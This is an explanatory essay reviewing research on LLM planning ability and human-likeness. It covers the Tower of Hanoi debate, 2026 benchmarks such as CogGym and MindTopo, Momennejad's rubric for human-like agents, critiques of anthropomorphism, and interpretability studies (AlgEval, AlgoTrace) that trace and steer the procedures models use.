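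A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the design of the test. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with writing most of the reply. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", and the automatic grader couldn't distinguish this from being unable to continue. Worse, some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues still counted the models as failing these puzzles.

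Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test also has a contamination problem. A Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model might write one from memory without working anything out.

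The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000 available, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the calculated limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another test with up to eight disks and an allowance of 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut off. The impossible puzzles don't explain every failure either, since Claude 3.7 failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which has an 11-move solution.

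A better explanation for at least part of the collapse is that small mistakes add up. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time and never corrects an error would solve five disks about 73 percent of the time but eight disks only about 8 percent of the time, even though it was no worse at choosing any single move. Consistent with this, Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the solution method didn't improve performance, so the difficulty was apparently in carrying out a long procedure, not in finding one. That is a real limitation, but it is different from being unable to plan.

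*LEAD* (2026) tests these possibilities separately by giving the model the best strategy and requiring it to write down both its move and the resulting position at every step. This record can show whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. In another version, the model receives only the current position and makes one move at a time.

### What models could do by late 2026

The 2026 studies of route-finding show much stronger performance than in 2023, but they use different tasks from CogEval's, so their results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 0 of 30. In *GROKE* (2026), models from Google's Gemini 3 series followed written directions through street maps presented as text. With the most reasoning time, they succeeded on 81.6 percent of the easy directions. The task's format is close to CogEval's, although following directions requires less planning than finding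 a route.

*MindTopo* (2026) contains harder problems in topology, which concerns how things connect and enclose each other. On its easy level, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 81.87 percent on planning tasks, while people scored 99.87 percent. GPT-6 Astra's overall average was 49.80 percent on planning tasks and 59.54 percent on tasks that required reasoning but no planning. Every model did worse on planning than on reasoning, and some did far worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning average, for example, was 22 percent of its reasoning average.

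The form of the problem still matters. *TraversalBench* (2026) tests whether models can trace a path in an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole sequence right 82 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 13 percent. A low score might come from poor vision, so it is weak evidence about planning from text.

Published tests on the Tower of Hanoi lag behind the latest models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine puzzles, included Claude 3.7, which was over a year old by then.

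The general conclusion of 2023, that LLMs have no out-of-the-box planning ability beyond simple cases, no longer holds. LLMs also no longer usually fail a three-disk Tower of Hanoi, or need a special prompt to reason step by step. But a good score on one kind of planning problem still doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Better models still need repeated testing. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get five answers in a row right only 86 percent of the time. A single try can't show how often the model fails, which matters to anyone who wants it to plan a delivery round every morning.

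## When an AI may be called human-like, and why behaviour is not enough

An AI system can solve a problem as often as people do without solving it the way they do. In *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, Momennejad (2022) separated three goals that researchers often treat as one when they call a system human-like: human-like behaviour, neural plausibility and engineering. A system is neurally plausible if its algorithms, representations or architecture resemble those of a brain. Engineering means solving practical or theoretical problems by whatever means work.

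Her main claim is that success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, chess programs play better than any person, but when researchers asked expert players whether the programs' sequences of moves looked human, the experts said they did not. Neuroscientists also found that the inner layers of some image-recognition networks could predict how neurons in the visual system respond to objects, which supports their neural plausibility. Yet the same kind of network mislabels a picture after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice.

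### Weak and strong forms

Momennejad calls behaviour weakly human-like if it matches people's overall score on a task, as a program might on Atari games. Strongly human-like behaviour also matches which items people get right and wrong, how long they take, how their performance changes between conditions, and how well they transfer what they've learned to related tasks.

Her own planning research comes close to the strong form. Volunteers learned two sequences, A-B-C and X-Y-Z. They then saw only the pairs B-Z and Y-C, with the endings swapped, and had to make choices that depended on knowing that A now led to Z. (CogEval's transition revaluation has the same structure.) An algorithm called SR-Dyna reproduced people's choices better than one that stored single steps and worked out the route when needed. SR-Dyna stores predictions several steps ahead and updates them by replaying past experience.

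Neural plausibility has weak and strong forms too. In the weak form, researchers might use a standard machine-learning method to analyse brain recordings without claiming that the brain works in a similar way. In the strong form, they also apply findings from neuroscience to AI, as with RatSLAM, a navigation system with an architecture like that of the hippocampus.

Similar overall scores can hide large differences in behaviour. In the Human Navigation Turing Test, researchers showed people pairs of videos from an Xbox game and asked which was more likely to show a human player. The test included two AI agents with similar benchmark scores. Neither passed, but the judges found one more human-like than the other. This kind of test measures only what looks human to an observer, and an agent could look human while choosing its route very differently from a person.

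### Sharing people's mistakes

In the Microsoft Research podcast, Momennejad gave a simpler version of the strong test. A human-like system should make the same kinds of mistakes as people, including biases such as giving extra weight to whatever came first or last. It should also find the same things easy or hard. If it doesn't, she would call it human-like only for specific tasks. She added that people use far less energy than machines and seem to need less data to learn something new. She also said it isn't clear that we want an entirely human-like system.

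A system can fail this test by performing too well. GPT-4's trouble with the three-disk Tower of Hanoi made it unlike people in 2023, but a model that never made mistakes on a puzzle where people often do would be unlike them too. People also differ from each other, so the test needs a threshold for similarity, but Momennejad doesn't specify one.

### 258 experiments on people and models

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per question. The experiments mostly concern commonsense reasoning, such as who deserves blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model does well by answering as people do.

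The main measure is R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect fit. The human figures below come from repeatedly splitting the participants in half, comparing the two halves' averages, and adjusting the result for the size of the full group.

| Format | Best model's fit to people | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
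| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The gap is large, but the human figures describe averages over many people. One person's answers would usually fit the average less well, so the gap doesn't mean that the best model is less typical than any individual person.

R² also does not detect some differences. A model that rated everyone's blame exactly 20 points higher than people did would still score 1. Wu and colleagues used a second measure that compares the whole spread of answers and would detect this difference. Ten runs of one LLM varied much less than the answers of a group of people, so they had to ask the models to state a spread.

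Larger models matched people better for text, images and video. Newer models did too, but much of this may be because they tend to be larger. When the analysis controlled for size among open-weight models, release date made a significant difference only for video.

Wu and colleagues considered whether models diverge from people because the models are smarter. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. People averaged 79 percent in these and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model also fitted people better in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments is a small sample, but the results don't support the idea that superior reasoning explains the gap. Noisy human data doesn't seem to explain it either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages fitted the original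 ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the rubric's terms, CogGym tests for more than the weak form of human-likeness, because it compares answers item by item, but for less than the strong form, because it leaves out response times. Its format can't yet handle tasks in which each step depends on the previous answer, so it can't test how a model explores a maze. Its results also don't show whether a model is neurally plausible, because a system could reproduce people's judgments by a completely different process.

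The results support Momennejad's claim that making models more capable and making them more human-like are different goals. Over the same two years, models nearly reached the ceiling on some well-known tests of science, mathematics and coding, while their fit to human judgments rose much more slowly. The results give less support to her view, stated in the rubric, that ever larger LLMs were unlikely to arrive at brain-like representations and pass careful tests of human-likeness. The best models are still far from passing, but larger ones have come closer.

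### One general ability or many?

Even within one topic, a model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another. A single score for human-likeness would hide this difference, and Momennejad similarly objects to treating intelligence as one all-purpose ability.

In the podcast she traced the idea to what psychologists call *g*, a general capacity to learn and reason that is separate from what a person knows. Critics say *g* puts too much weight on logic, on Western ideas of intelligence and on individuals working alone. Momennejad thinks the concept may still contain something useful, because people can transfer reasoning from one field to another. She would also accept "general" as a description of an assistant with a broad range of skills. She doubts only the idea of a system that can do everything.

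Momennejad notes that intelligence evolved several times, in species with different problems to solve. She also notes that damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can leave a patient's IQ score unchanged but make it hard for them to keep a job or a relationship. She therefore wants to borrow tests from research on other species as well, including rodents, fruit flies and worms.

These are good reasons to test abilities separately, but weaker reasons to doubt that one system could acquire most of them. Evolution's route to intelligence needn't be the only one, and a single LLM can now do well in science, mathematics and coding.

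### Programmable machines

CogEval takes a functionalist approach, which leaves aside whether a model is human-like. Momennejad and colleagues thought their results fitted a view of LLMs as "programmable machines with natural language as their programming language" better than a view of them as agents with intelligence comparable to that of humans and animals. On the first view, a prompt works like a program, and a sufficiently detailed one can make the model carry out an algorithm step by step.

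The planner made of several GPT-4 calls fits this description well, since its prompts assigned the roles in plain English and didn't need to mention the brain. The planning study fits less well, because explaining breadth-first search to GPT-4 helped only some of the time. If English worked like an ordinary programming language, the explanation should have made GPT-4 run the search. The two views are compatible, since people can also follow written instructions.

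Together, the rubric, the podcast and the CogEval paper amount to a warning against anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that aren't human. In the rubric, Momennejad also complained that engineers borrow psychological terms too loosely. In psychology, "attention" means selecting some of what one perceives, while in LLMs it is closer to looking something up in an indexed memory.

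CogEval doesn't always follow this warning itself. Its use of "hallucinate" is fairly harmless because the word has a checkable meaning, which is that the model's route uses a connection that isn't in the graph. "Invent a connection" would have worked as well. "Understand" is more of a problem. In their preprint, Momennejad and colleagues suggest that LLMs may fail to plan because they don't understand cognitive maps. If understanding a map means being able to plan with it, this explanation only restates the failure, and if it means knowing which places are connected, the models mostly had that knowledge.

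Such language is common in the field. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a technology better than "it". The share of LLM paper abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024.

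Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words. They list five:

- human-like methods are the best ones for models to use
- models must reason explicitly about human values to be safe and helpful
- tests designed around people are the right way to measure models
- human-like intentions or moral judgments apply to what models do
- conversation with a model works like conversation with a person

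CogEval partly relies on the assumption about tests, since its tasks come from human experiments. Momennejad could reply that rats passed similar tests, so the tasks aren't specifically human. But experiments designed for humans and animals might still miss abilities that only machines have. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human analogies with some important advances, including step-by-step prompting, and don't want to abolish them.

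### The opposite mistake

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to dismissing LLMs as "just" next-token predictors or "just" machines without saying what they lack. They argue that a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, but it would be silly to call people merely "next-child producers". Most current LLMs also go through further training that rewards helpful or correct answers, so prediction isn't their only goal.

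One could support the "just a machine" argument by defining cognition as something only humans have, but Hussain and colleagues think this would hold back research. Scientists once thought emotion and self-awareness were uniquely human, and later found it useful to attribute them to other animals. Hussain and colleagues recommend applying the same standards to people and LLMs, and settling disagreements with empirical tests. They don't argue that LLMs think, only that these two arguments fail to show that they don't.

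This is mostly compatible with Momennejad's position, since they explicitly exempt studies that identify specific deficits, as CogEval does. But they also argue, in a point that does apply to CogEval, that someone who says a model is only remembering should provide evidence and explain why remembering is incompatible with thinking, given how often people rely on memory.

In the planning study, the models may have solved the easier problems by altering remembered routes, but their answers alone couldn't confirm this. If SR-Dyna describes human planning well, people also rely partly on stored predictions that span several steps. A model that relies on stored routes might therefore be more like us than the contrast between planning and memory suggests.

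### Which procedure produced the answer?

A child who says that seven times eight is 56 may have added up seven eights or remembered the multiplication table. The answer is the same, but only a child who added is likely to manage seven times 23. AlgEval is a proposal for telling such cases apart in LLMs. Eberle and colleagues want researchers to name the algorithms a model might be using, work out what each would look like inside the model, and check for it. They criticize much existing work on the insides of models for collecting isolated mechanisms, often without a clear hypothesis.

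Their programme has five steps:

1. Build a library of primitives, the basic operations that make up algorithms, such as copying an item or detecting a repeated one.
2. Collect simple tasks that can't be solved without particular primitives.
3. Collect the mechanisms that carry out these primitives inside models, along with tools for finding them.
4. Study how the primitives combine, and whether the same combinations turn up in other tasks and models.
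5. Disable or alter the suspected mechanism and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

In a case study, Eberle and colleagues described a small tree of rooms to the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, using a prompt based on CogEval, and asked whether a given path was valid, yes or no. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller model), and the team tested whether these layers carried out a standard search, such as breadth-first or depth-first, step by step.

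They first looked at attention, which shows how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. Just before the smaller model answered, 14 of its 32 layers gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path, and only three gave more to rooms on the wrong one. The early and middle layers linked pairs of connected rooms. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct answer around layer 19.

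They then took the two rooms with the most similar representations in each of the model's layers as the current step of the search. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which the standard searches could have visited the rooms. On average, only 18 percent of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24 percent matched depth-first search. The larger model gave similar results. Eberle and colleagues concluded that the models gradually directed attention towards the right path instead of searching the tree exhaustively.

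This is good evidence against the hypothesis they tested. The analysis assumes that the most similar pair of rooms marks the current step, so it could miss a search that left a different trace. The tree was also only two steps deep, which leaves little to search. The team's further suggestion that current models don't build a full model of their environment seems too strong for such a small example. They also didn't carry out their own fifth step, and without disabling anything, they couldn't tell whether the attention pattern produced the answer or merely accompanied it.

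### Changing the steps from inside

A follow-up study, *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025), did include interventions. The team, which again included Eberle and Momennejad, mainly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it with extra training in reasoning. The tasks were logic problems, competition mathematics, graph navigation and the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

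The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote out its reasoning, sorted the activity into 50 clusters, and looked at the text that accompanied each cluster. One cluster accompanied the nearest-neighbour rule, which is to always go to the closest unvisited city next. Another accompanied checks and corrections. They used each such cluster to calculate a vector, a pattern of activity that they could add to the model while it worked.

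Adding the nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of routes that followed this rule by up to 56 percent over the baseline. A vector for generating routes raised the number of different valid routes by up to 144 percent. Subtracting the vector for calculating distances made the model less likely to calculate them. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the attention patterns in the first case study, because they show that the internal activity can cause the behaviour.

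The effects were not fully selective, since the nearest-neighbour vector also raised the number of different routes by up to 72 percent. All these figures are the largest effects across several layers and strengths of intervention. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters don't always correspond to a known algorithm. They also tested whether primitives combine, by adding a vector for finding the end of a path to one for comparing rewards. The combined vector let Llama-3-8B do a task that needed both almost as well as if it had seen worked examples, but the same approach failed in some other models.

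They also found that one model can use more than one procedure for the same kind of problem. Phi-4 searched by brute force in some of its attempts at the travelling salesperson problem, and in the rest it guessed a route at random and didn't try to improve it. Someone who scored only the final answers would have given a correct guess the same mark as a successful search.
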